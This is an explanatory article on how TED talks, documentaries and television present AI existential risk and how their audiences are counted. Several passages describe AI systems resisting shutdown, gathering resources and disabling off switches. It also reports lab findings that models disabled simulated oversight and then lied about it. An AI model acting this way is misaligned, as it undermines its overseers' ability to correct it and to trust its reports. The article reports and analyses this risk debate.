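# Documentaries, TED talks and television appearances on AI existential risk

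## The argument, the formats and how audiences are counted

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing, raised versions of this worry in the twentieth century, before the technology existed. For decades it stayed mostly in specialist essays and science fiction. Since 2009, film-makers, conference speakers, broadcasters, comedians and witnesses before Congress have presented it to mass audiences. How much of the reasoning those audiences heard depended a good deal on how long the speaker had. Claims about audience size also vary with who did the counting.

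### The core argument

Most of these warnings draw on the same reasoning, which has four steps:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability.
2. Their goals may differ from ours.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Humans may then be unable to correct it.

The claim that AI may exceed human ability is a forecast. Its end point is usually called superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. The argument does not depend on this happening by a particular date, or on the machine being conscious or malicious.

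A machine could be very intelligent and still have the wrong goals, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Its orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a machine could apply that skill to counting grains of sand on a beach as well as to curing disease. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, and it can fail in mundane ways. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback on answers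 made AI systems better at convincing the people who graded them, but no more accurate.

The argument depends most on the claim about resources and shutdown, which newcomers tend to find the strangest. Bostrom calls it instrumental convergence. An agent with a goal some way in the future can act to bring it about only if the agent is still running then. So it has a reason to keep running whatever the goal is, even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival. For similar reasons, it has grounds to stop anyone from rewriting its goals, and to gather money, computing power or materials, which help with nearly any project.

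Researchers use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer correct such a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes two routes to this outcome. People may cede control passively, or AI systems may actively undermine the measures that restrain them. The four-step argument describes the active route. According to Bengio and colleagues, this route requires a system to have the capability to undermine control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gives it access and opportunity. Laboratory work offers some evidence on capability and propensity. Models that researchers told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done.

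Some researchers reject the conclusion because they expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others find the evidence thin. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), for example, rated loss-of-control scenarios as only weakly plausible but still supported continued monitoring.

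People who take the argument seriously often give a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an article from September 2026, collects several. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has estimated 10 to 20 per cent, Elon Musk has gone as high as 20, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 25. Broadcasters like to present these figures side by side, but they measure different things. Hinton's is for human extinction, while Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly", which could include much less severe outcomes. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, gave a figure of over 10 per cent for extinction within the next decade, which is a much stronger claim than the same percentage with no deadline.

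### What fits in each format

TED began as a conference on technology, entertainment and design and now publishes its talks online for free. It strictly limits speakers to 18 minutes. Its curator, Chris Anderson, called that long enough to be serious and short enough to hold attention, in an answer reproduced in Labnol's *Why Are TED Talks 18 Minutes Long?* He also compared it to a coffee break, after which people forward the link to two or three friends. TED's staff coach speakers well in advance, so the audience hears a polished monologue. Nobody interrupts to object, and the speaker has time for all four steps and a story or two.

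A news segment lasts a few minutes, and the presenter chooses the questions. A feature documentary lasts about an hour and a half, which the director divides among a dozen or more interviewees. Each of them may speak on camera for hours but appear only in fragments, and the director decides the finished argument. A broadcast lecture series allows the most time, since one speaker can spend a whole lecture on a single step of the argument and then take questions from the audience. In a US congressional hearing, witnesses give short opening statements, after which each member typically has five minutes for both questions and answers, so a member who makes a long speech leaves the witness little time to respond.

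A guest with three minutes on a morning programme has time for only a short version of the argument. At about 150 words a minute, the slot holds about 450 words, some of them the presenter's. The guest can say roughly that a very capable machine told to make paperclips has reason to prevent us switching it off, because it can't make paperclips when it is off, and that it may be clever enough to succeed.

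That summary is fair, but it leaves out much of Bostrom's paper. His orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it does not establish how likely anyone is to build the paperclip machine. His argument for self-preservation covers agents whose goals extend into the future, and he claims only that they would care about survival "to some degree" and under a fairly wide range of conditions. Software that can copy itself might have little reason to protect any one copy. An agent might change its own goals on purpose, for instance to convince a partner that it will keep a bargain. The guest also had no time to discuss deployment, though a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

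Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about these ideas before Bostrom, called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom thought the word misleading, because most people have good reason to file a tax return but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. A guest in a hurry will probably say that the machine "wants to survive", and viewers will picture an instinct. Most of these cuts make the conclusion sound more certain than it does in the paper. They may also make it easier to dismiss, since a machine with a survival instinct is familiar from films and the reasoning meant to replace that image is cut first.

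### Framing and agenda-setting

Cuts of this kind are one source of framing, the choice of what a report stresses, which shapes how its audience understands the issue. For example, Axios explained that a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The article then asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison leads readers to judge the same figure by the standards of air travel.

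Agenda-setting is the media's influence on which issues people think about, whatever they conclude. When a researcher's resignation post drew over 110 million views on the social network X in September 2026, p(doom) went from an esoteric debate to a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and ordinary people, according to Axios. Many of them may have thought the estimates absurd, but the subject was still on the agenda, alongside Americans' existing worries about jobs, power bills and data centres.

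### How audiences are counted

Both effects should depend on how many people are watching, and each medium has its own unit for measuring that. Online, the unit is the view, which is one play of a video as reported by the platform. A view count doesn't show how many different people watched or whether they watched to the end.

TED talks have at least two view counts, one on TED.com and one on YouTube. Foung and Kwan, in *Science Communication through TED Talks*, compared 1,491 talks across the two sites, replicating a 2013 study by Cassidy Sugimoto and Mike Thelwall. The 2013 study found an average of 517,437 views on TED's own site and 99,184 on YouTube, so a talk's apparent audience could differ fivefold depending on which count is used. TED's December 2013 list of favourites, which a blog reposted as *The 20 most popular TED talks* (2014), combined figures from TED.com, YouTube, iTunes,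 Hulu, embedded players and downloads, so adding a YouTube count to such a total would count some plays twice.

The definition of a view has changed too. Pew Research Center's *A Week in the Life of Popular YouTube Channels* (2019) noted that YouTube had not released a threshold and that outsiders put it at 30 seconds or more. In March 2025 YouTube began counting every start or replay of its short vertical videos, with no minimum watch time. Since 24 August 2026 it has counted views in all formats from the first frame, even when a video autoplays because a cursor is resting on its thumbnail. YouTube keeps the stricter measure as "engaged views", but Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Changes How It Counts Views On Long-Form & Live* points out that ordinary viewers cannot see that number and that the public one will probably rise. Views of an interview from autumn 2026 are therefore counted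 by a looser standard than views of one from 2023 were.

Television ratings normally give an average audience. CIMM's *Average Audience Rating* (2012), an entry in an American industry glossary, explains that Nielsen averages the number of people watching in each minute of the programme. Reach is the number of different people who watched at least a little. VirtualOz's *Audience vs Total Minutes vs Reach*, from an Australian ratings service, works through five minutes of television in which the average audience was 1,000,000 and the reach 1,270,000, because some people left while others arrived. The gap is much larger over a season. The CBS news magazine *60 Minutes* averaged 9.1 million viewers in 2025–26, and CBS News also reports that it reached more than one in three Americans, which is well over 100 million people. Both figures can be true, so a publicist may quote whichever is more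 favourable.

Nielsen estimates these audiences from a panel of more than 42,000 homes, which it now combines with data from set-top boxes and smart televisions in 45 million households. Barrett Media puts the previous season's average for *60 Minutes* at 8.3 million, and some of the rise since then may come from the newer method. Clips make the total audience harder to estimate. TheWrap's *Trump '60 Minutes' Interview Scores 14 Million Viewers, Biggest Audience Since 2021* reports 14 million television viewers for one edition of the programme and 144.9 million video views on social media. The second figure is about ten times the first, but this does not mean that ten times as many people saw the interview.

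Netflix has used at least three measures of viewing. Until January 2020 it counted a household, meaning an account, once somebody had watched 70 per cent of a film or of a single episode. It then switched to counting households that "chose to watch", which meant watching for at least two minutes, according to MediaPost's *Netflix Adds 8.8M Subscribers In Q4, Intros New Viewership Reporting Method*. The new figures were about 35 per cent higher on average. The nature series *Our Planet*, for example, had 33 million households under the old rule and 45 million under the new one, according to Engadget's *Netflix changes how it counts viewing popularity, pumps up 'The Witcher'* (2020). Since June 2023 Netflix has ranked titles by hours viewed divided by running time, as it describes in *To All the Metrics I've Loved Before*. Under this measure, ten million hours spent on a 100-minute film count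 as six million views, whether six million households finished it or twelve million stopped halfway. Netflix says in *What We Watched the Second Half of 2024* that the measure correlates highly with the number of people who finish a title.

Box office receipts measure ticket revenue, so the size of the audience has to be estimated from the ticket price. At ten dollars a ticket, a documentary that takes one million dollars has sold 100,000 tickets. That is a tiny audience by television standards, though everyone paid and most probably stayed to the end. Receipts leave out later streaming and free screenings.

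One way to compare the audiences of a TED talk and a television programme is to multiply the number of plays or viewers by the minutes watched. Sam Harris's 2016 talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, had 6,197,515 plays on TED.com in May 2024. It runs for 14 minutes 27 seconds, so if every play went to the end, people watched about 90 million minutes in total. If the average play lasted five minutes, the total was 31 million. *60 Minutes* averaged 8.3 million viewers in 2024–25, and a 13-minute report with that audience would total about 108 million minutes.

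That seems to favour television, but the calculation relies on a guess about how long people watched the talk, and it can't convert plays into a number of people. Some of the six million plays were repeats, while more than 8.3 million people saw part of the broadcast. The YouTube copy of Harris's talk had 3.7 million views on an undated count, but TED.com's counter may already include some or all of them. Harris's viewers could be anywhere in the world and watched over nearly eight years, and many had chosen a talk about AI. The *60 Minutes* audience was American, watched mostly on a single evening, and may have tuned in for a different story. A single evening's broadcast is probably more useful for setting a political agenda, because colleagues and legislators have all seen the same thing by Monday.

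## TED talks on superintelligence, 2015 to 2018

Between 2015 and 2018, four speakers used TED's eighteen-minute format to explain why superintelligence might be dangerous. Nick Bostrom and Sam Harris focused mostly on the danger, while Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, and Max Tegmark, a physicist, said more about what to do. All four had time to present the whole argument, but they defended only some of its steps and relied on good analogies for the others.

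### Bostrom's scale and the expert polls

Bostrom spoke at TED2015, the year after he published his book *Superintelligence*. According to the transcript in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he began by comparing the brain of Kanzi, an ape that had learned 200 symbols, with that of Ed Witten, a leading string theorist. Bostrom argued that the differences between them, in size and perhaps in some details of wiring, can't be very complicated, because only 250,000 generations separate us from our common ancestor and complicated mechanisms evolve slowly. He concluded that a few fairly minor changes took us from broken branches to intercontinental missiles.

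Bostrom then drew a scale of intelligence that started at zero and ran through a mouse, a chimpanzee and the village idiot to Ed Witten. He placed the last two almost side by side, whereas most people imagine the village idiot at one end and Einstein or Witten far away at the other. He said AI might need many years of hard work to reach each of the earlier marks, but after the village idiot, "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten."

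The picture corrects a mistake about how much people differ. It is weaker as a forecast, because a small difference between two brains could still be hard to engineer. It also places intelligence on a single line, which suits machines badly. In 2015, computers could beat everyone at chess, but AI could barely guide a robot to open a door, as *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) reported in the New Yorker. Bostrom knew of this difficulty. In their survey paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), he and the philosopher Vincent Müller conceded that it was unclear whether intelligence could be compared along a single dimension.

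The talk's dates also came from that survey. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 replied. Respondents estimated when there would be an even chance of a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They then assumed that such a machine existed and estimated how soon superintelligence would follow and how things would turn out for humanity in the long run.

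| Group | Replies | Even chance of human-level AI (median) | Superintelligence within 2 years of that (median) | Within 30 years (median) | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
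| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 8% |

Bostrom told the TED audience that the median answer for human-level AI was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group, and that nobody really knows. That was accurate, and the dates vary surprisingly little. He left out the estimates of how quickly superintelligence would follow, which the most-cited authors gave only a 5 per cent chance of happening within two years. "A few moments" was a figure of speech, but viewers who heard the poll and saw the scale in the same talk could easily have assumed that the experts endorsed both. At least one retelling also got the dates wrong. Haas (2015), in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, a post for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, said the polls pointed to superintelligence itself by 2040 or 2050.

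There are also reasons to doubt the sample. Bostrom described the respondents as some of the world's leading AI experts, which best fits the 29 most-cited authors among them. About two-thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise or host. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three answers, too few to draw conclusions from. Müller and Bostrom said they were gauging perceptions, and noted that people tend to predict AI about 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are asked.

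The rest of the talk was about goals. Bostrom imagined giving an AI the goal of making humans smile. A weak system would do useful or amusing things, but a superintelligent one would find it more effective to take control of the world and put electrodes into people's facial muscles. In another example, an AI given a hard mathematical problem turns the planet into a computer to solve it, and humans become a threat because they might interrupt it. Bostrom called these cartoon examples and compared them to the myth of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. He concluded that anyone who gives a powerful machine an objective had better make sure it covers everything they care about.

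He doubted that people could simply switch the machine off, arguing that chimpanzees had good reasons to switch off humanity but never managed it because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. He also didn't trust disconnecting the computer from any network to contain it, since ordinary hackers already get past such barriers by tricking employees. He instead proposed a system that uses its intelligence to learn what people value and is motivated to act on it. He was fairly optimistic that this was possible, but worried that somebody would work out how to build superintelligence before anyone had worked out how to make it safe.

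### Harris's three premises

At TEDSummit in June 2016, Harris asked why the dangers of superintelligence don't frighten people. He said that if he convinced an audience that their grandchildren would probably live through a global famine, nobody would think, "I like this TED Talk." Death by science fiction, he said, is fun by contrast, and he admitted that he couldn't summon the right emotion either. The audience's frequent laughter gave some support to his claim that people enjoy the subject.

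Harris's case has three premises: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, we will keep improving our intelligent machines, and humans are probably nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. He argued that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming must reject one of these. He added that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress at all will get us there.

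Continued improvement doesn't guarantee that machines will reach human ability. Suppose that human ability is 100 on some scale and machines are at 50. If they gain 20 points in one decade, 10 in the next, 5 in the one after that and so on, they will improve forever and never pass 90. The brain proves that matter can reach 100, but our methods might still fall short. Harris therefore needs the stronger premise that improvement won't taper off below the human level. That premise was reasonable to dispute in 2016, but progress since then has made it much harder to dispute.

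The gap between superintelligence and disaster is bigger. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, presented Harris's premises as grounds for thinking superintelligent AI inevitable. They can't establish more than that, because none of them mentions goals. Yet Harris had opened by saying that it was very difficult to see how advances in AI wouldn't destroy us or inspire us to destroy ourselves. He supported this with a comparison to ants. We don't hate ants, and we sometimes step over them on the pavement, but we kill them without a qualm if they get in the way of a new building. A machine much more competent than us might treat us with the same disregard if its goals differed even slightly from ours. The comparison shows how bad a difference in goals could be, but it gives no reason to expect one. Bostrom had given a reason in his talk, using the examples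 of the smiling humans and King Midas.

Harris made a better argument near the end, in reply to people who hoped to keep AI safe by connecting it to human brains. He said that building superintelligence alone is probably easier than also completing the neuroscience needed to connect it to brains, and that companies and governments that believe they are in a race will do the easier thing first. The same reasoning applies to any safety measure that takes extra time, even if nobody involved is malicious.

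The most striking figure in the talk was Harris's estimate that a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week, because electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones. The arithmetic is fine, since a million weeks is about 19,000 years, but the figure is the shakiest in the talk because Harris treated the speed of a component as the speed of a thought. If a computer must perform a thousand operations in sequence to match one step in the brain, its advantage shrinks to a thousandfold. Much research also consists of waiting for experiments to finish. Even at a thousandfold, a week would yield 19 years of work, so his point that such a machine would be hard to supervise may still hold.

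Harris's argument about timing was stronger. He said that a long wait for superintelligence is not reassuring in itself, because nobody knows how long it will take to make it safe. He was responding to researchers who often told him not to worry because it was 50 or 100 years away. He borrowed Russell's analogy that if aliens wrote to say they would arrive in 50 years, we would feel more urgency than we do about AI.

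### Russell's robot and its off switch

*3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017) gave the clearest account of why a machine might resist us. Russell imagined telling a robot to fetch some coffee. Like the paperclip machine, the robot has a reason to disable its off switch and, Russell said, to taser the other customers in Starbucks. He asked the audience to remember one thing, that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which explains self-preservation without suggesting that machines have a survival instinct.

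Russell blamed the usual definition of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it pursues that objective intelligently. He proposed three principles to replace it:

1. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences about how life should go.
2. The robot doesn't know what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them mainly by observing the choices people make.

An example with invented numbers shows why the robot's uncertainty matters. Suppose the robot is considering an action with a 70 per cent chance of doing its owner 10 points of good and a 30 per cent chance of doing 10 points of harm. If it disables its off switch and acts, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. If it leaves the switch alone, an owner who can tell good from harm will stop only the harmful action, so the robot can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points. The robot therefore serves its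 own objective better by leaving the switch alone. A robot certain that the action was good would expect 10 points either way and would have no reason to protect the switch. Russell said that researchers can calculate this incentive and that it depends directly on how uncertain the machine is about its objective. He added that they can prove people are better off with such a robot than without it.

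After Russell's talk, TED's curator, Chris Anderson, asked him what would stop a superintelligent robot from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its own programming. Russell answered that the robot would become more certain only as it became more correct. That is true if the robot interprets the evidence properly. But a robot that grew confident in a mistaken idea of what people want would lose its reason to accept correction when people most needed to correct it.

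Anderson also asked why engineers couldn't hardwire a rule to obey anyone who reaches for the switch. Russell thought this a terrible idea, because nobody wants a five-year-old to be able to turn off a self-driving car on the way to preschool. The robot should be more willing to accept shutdown from a rational person than from a random or malicious one. But this makes safety depend on the robot's opinion of us. In the example above, an owner who makes the wrong choice 40 per cent of the time lowers the value of leaving the switch alone from 7 points to 3, while going ahead is worth 4, so the robot would do better to ignore the owner. A robot that had underestimated its owner's judgement would be resisting somebody who was right.

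Russell acknowledged that much work remained. People behave badly and make mistakes, so a robot can't read their preferences directly from their behaviour. The Go champion Lee Sedol, for example, played a losing move without wanting to lose. Russell thought the hardest problem was weighing the preferences of so many people. An assistant devoted to one user might delay the UN secretary-general's plane so that the user could make a forgotten anniversary dinner, while one devoted to everybody might leave its hungry owner to help people in South Sudan. Russell discussed such problems at greater length in his 2021 BBC lectures.

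### Tegmark's rocket, and what the speakers wanted

Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, organised his 2018 talk around a comparison between AI and a rocket, which needs power, steering and a destination. In Amara's transcript of the talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he describes AI's growing power as water rising over a landscape of tasks, with the hardest on the peaks. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point at which the water covers everything and machines match humans at all tasks. Like Bostrom, he cited surveys, saying that most AI researchers expected AGI within decades, but he also mentioned Rodney Brooks, a well-known roboticist who thought it would take hundreds of years.

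The part of the talk about steering dealt with safety. People invented fire, made mistakes and then invented the fire extinguisher, and did much the same with cars and seat belts. Tegmark thought that learning from mistakes was a lousy strategy for nuclear weapons or AGI, because there might be no chance to learn from the first one. When people accused him of scaremongering, he pointed to NASA, which worked through everything that could go wrong before it launched Apollo 11. He said that people at MIT call this safety engineering. This answer let him discuss disaster with an audience that likes technology and still sound like an enthusiast.

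Max Tegmark was the only speaker to spend several minutes on what kind of future people might want with superintelligence. He said people could keep it under control like an "enslaved god", but whoever controlled it would then have enormous power. They could also hand the world over to machines as worthy descendants, or build AI that shares our values and leaves us free to choose among many kinds of society. He said comparatively little about human extinction.

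None of the four speakers wanted to stop AI development. Harris thought that we would inevitably build superintelligence. Russell rejected the idea of giving up AI research, saying, "I'm not having that." Tegmark said that staying low-tech was suicide from a cosmic perspective, because an asteroid or supervolcano would eventually wipe us out. Their requests were correspondingly mild and gave viewers outside the field very little to do. Bostrom wanted researchers to solve as much of the control problem as possible in advance. Harris, who said he had no solution, recommended that more people think about the problem and proposed something like a Manhattan Project to prevent an arms race and align AI with our interests. Russell invited economists, sociologists and moral philosophers to collaborate. Tegmark wanted more safety research, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and a public conversation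 about the future. He returned to the subject after ChatGPT's release, in *How to keep AI under control* (2023).

TED's own view counts, copied by a transcript site no later than 12 January 2020, were 5,024,015 for Harris, 4,632,705 for Bostrom, 1,465,832 for Russell and 1,409,007 for Tegmark. Harris's and Bostrom's talks, which focused on the danger, together had more than three times the views of the other two, which focused on remedies. The difference may be due more to fame and timing than to fear. Harris was a best-selling author with a popular podcast, and Tegmark's talk had been available for less than two years. By June 2026 TED.com showed 1,663,696 plays for Tegmark, only about 255,000 more, so the boom that followed ChatGPT evidently brought few viewers to his talk on TED's site.

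### Booch and the sceptical researchers

All four speakers compared humans to animals: chimpanzees, ants, gorillas and the West African black rhino, which humans drove extinct without hating it. Rhinos didn't train humans the way people train AI, and Grady Booch, a software engineer at IBM, based his reply on that difference. In *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, a talk at TED@IBM, he said that engineers teach these systems rather than program them, and pass on some of their values in the process. His example was an AI legal assistant, which would learn a sense of mercy and justice along with the law. He said he would trust such a machine at least as much as a well-trained human. TED counted 2,866,438 views of his talk by January 2020, nearly twice as many as Russell's.

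Booch also argued that "super knowing is very different than super doing". He said that HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, threatened its crew only because it controlled the whole ship, and that nobody is building an AI that controls the whole world. He joked that we can always unplug AI systems.

Booch's point about command is serious, since a machine needs access as well as ability to do damage. But he described Bostrom as arguing that machines would develop an insatiable thirst for information and so discover goals contrary to ours, whereas in Bostrom's examples people supply the goal and specify it badly. Booch also didn't answer Bostrom's point that an intelligent adversary plans for the off switch. The remark about knowing and doing counts against Booch's own case, because a system that knows what mercy is may still not act mercifully. The agent in the previous section was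 also trained, and it still went to the coin's old location. Bostrom and Russell both wanted machines to learn human values, so they disagreed with Booch mainly about whether machines would do so by default.

Many AI researchers were even more skeptical. Khatchadourian wrote that the people who say AI is not a problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence". One leading researcher said he didn't worry about it for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars, a remark Harris quoted on stage as an example of frightening reassurance. Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, thought the debate was really about religion. But the Slate Star Codex blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed researchers who took the concern seriously, including David McAllester, a fellow of the AI society AAAI, who thought machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves.

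### The dispute over Bostrom's polls

In March 2016 AAAI quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to 193 of its fellows and asked them a single question: when did they think we would achieve it? AAAI sent the question on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and 25 per cent said never.

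Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He combined the last two groups and reported that about 92 per cent considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* also quotes an anonymous fellow who called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and was tempted to describe him as the Donald Trump of AI.

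Russell, one of the 80, had answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to find himself among the unworried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anybody about a threat. Bostrom had, and more than half of the most-cited authors who responded gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Bostrom's book didn't depend on an early date either. He had written that the experts in his own surveys probably put too little weight on late arrival. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

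Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point. The most-cited authors gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050 and then even odds of superintelligence within another 30 years. People with those views, asked in 2016, would mostly have ticked "more than 25 years". But Dafoe and Russell exaggerated a little in calling the two surveys entirely consistent. A quarter of Etzioni's respondents said never, whereas only 7 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 ticked "never" for even odds of human-level AI, though that was an easier milestone. Etzioni's survey also had a higher response rate, with 41 per cent of the fellows replying, against 29 per cent of the most-cited authors. "More than half" of 29 people may be as few as 15. From 2016 onwards AI Impacts ran much larger surveys.

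Etzioni apologised for printing the Trump comparison and said that time would tell on the rest. The two sides disagreed less than the headlines implied. In an Inverse article, Etzioni accepts that malevolent AI is reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years, and objects only to calling it urgent. The forum post *new article from oren etzioni* lists the warning signs he later said would change his mind about the timing: machines that formulate their own learning problems, AI doctors, success at limited versions of the Turing test, and fully self-driving cars. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

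## Documentary films on AI, 2009 to 2020

TED speakers could describe a superintelligent machine, but documentary directors had none to film. Between 2009 and 2020, directors who wanted to warn about the future mostly filmed experts talking and cut away to robots and old science fiction. Others filmed algorithmic harm, the damage done by automated systems already in use, such as biased face recognition or manipulative feeds. They had more to show, and one of their films, *The Social Dilemma*, had by far the largest audience of any of these films.

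### Kurzweil and Herzog

*Transcendent Man* (2009) is Barry Ptolemy's portrait of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects machines to reach human-level intelligence in 2029 and people to merge with them afterwards. Kurzweil does most of the talking. He is hopeful about AI and wants it to recreate his dead father. The film's warning comes from Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who predicts that billions will die in a war between people who want to build godlike machines and people who want to stop them. Because he expects people to do the killing, his forecast has little to do with machines that resist correction. The film never had a wide cinema release.

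Jens Schanze's *Plug & Pray* (2010) gave Kurzweil a stronger opponent in Joseph Weizenbaum, a former MIT professor who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later turned against much of his own field. Weizenbaum thought it was morally wrong to hand some decisions to machines, however capable they became.

Werner Herzog's *Lo and Behold* (2016) is about the internet, and only part of the film covers AI. Elon Musk appears briefly and gives the clearest account of misalignment in any of these films. He imagines a fund manager who tells an AI to maximise the value of a portfolio. The AI might bet against consumer companies, buy shares in arms makers and start a war. It need not be malicious to do this, and a real fund might well set that goal. Critics liked the film but wrote mostly about Herzog's curiosity and his deadpan questions, such as whether a roboticist loves his football-playing robot.

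### *Do You Trust This Computer?*

Chris Paine, who had made *Who Killed the Electric Car?*, put the danger from AI at the centre of *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018). In Cinetic Media and Papercut Films' press release, *Artificial Intelligence Documentary Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), he says he got the idea when he plugged his phone into his laptop, saw the question that became his title and realised his answer was no. Messenger Mountain News, a local paper in California, instead traces the film to an open letter on AI that followed a meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Musk and Max Tegmark signed it.

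Both men appear in the film, along with Kurzweil, Stuart Russell, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng and Jonathan Nolan, who co-created the television series *Westworld*. In 78 minutes Paine covers factory robots, surgery, self-driving cars, radiologists' jobs, election advertising, military drones and superintelligence. Divided equally among two dozen people, the running time would give each just over three minutes.

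Thaddeus Wadleigh, the cinematographer, told the Messenger that the crew had expected to show what advanced AI would look like, but found that nobody knew. Paine filled some of the gap with clips from old films, including *The Terminator*.

Musk makes the film's main statement of existential risk. In a passage that Inverse quotes, he says that AI doesn't have to be evil to destroy humanity, and that if it has a goal and people are in the way, it will destroy them "as a matter of course without even thinking about it". He compares this to road builders flattening an anthill, much as Sam Harris did at TED. Like Harris, he gives no reason why people would be in the way, though his portfolio example from Herzog's film would have given one.

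Most news reports picked up Musk's line about an "immortal dictator". Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* quotes him as saying that a company or small group with a godlike superintelligence could take over the world, and that an evil human dictator will at least die one day, whereas an AI would rule forever. These are two different dangers, because a company's superintelligence would be obeying its owners, while a machine that ruled by itself would have escaped its makers' control. Progress on alignment would help prevent a machine from taking over, but it might make the company's takeover easier. Musk's phrase covers both cases, which probably helped it spread but left viewers unsure what action to support.

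Musk also had interests of his own, though that doesn't make him wrong. According to GeekWire, he singled out Google DeepMind, saying that a small software update could let its AI take control of Google's whole system. DeepMind competed with OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded. He proposed that people join with AI through brain implants, which his company Neuralink was developing. Sam Harris's TED talk had already given a reason to doubt that such implants would be ready in time.

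In his *Director's Statement*, posted in August 2018, Paine calls the existential threat from autonomous weapons the film's biggest concern. Russell argues on screen that such weapons are weapons of mass destruction because one person with a program could launch any number of them. That danger is serious and doesn't require superintelligence, but it would take much more argument than the film has time for to show that it could lead to human extinction.

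### Musk's free weekend and the reviews

The film opened in Los Angeles on 5 April 2018, with a run at a single cinema in Santa Monica. Musk, one of its most prominent interviewees, then paid for anyone in the world to stream it free that weekend, which gave the film its largest audience. He said in BroadwayWorld's *DO YOU TRUST THIS COMPUTER Documentary Now Streaming Online for Free* (2018) that he thought it important that many people see it. He also did much of the publicity, promoting the film on Twitter, which led to news stories such as Ducharme's *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (2018) in Fortune.

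Nobody has established how large that audience was. On the Saturday, Musk tweeted that the film had received 5 million views in 36 hours, according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Is Paying For Free Streaming of a New Documentary* (2018). Some months later, the producers told Messenger Mountain News that the film's website had attracted 14 million visitors and that the film had been viewed 1.4 million times. The producers' viewing count covers a longer period but is less than a third of Musk's, so the two can't be measuring the same thing. Musk may have counted every start, including plays on social media, while the producers may have counted only plays on their own site or only longer ones.

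The lower figure is safer to use. If all 1.4 million viewings were complete, people watched about 109 million minutes, roughly the total viewing time of a single 13-minute *60 Minutes* report. That is still remarkable for a documentary with almost no cinema release.

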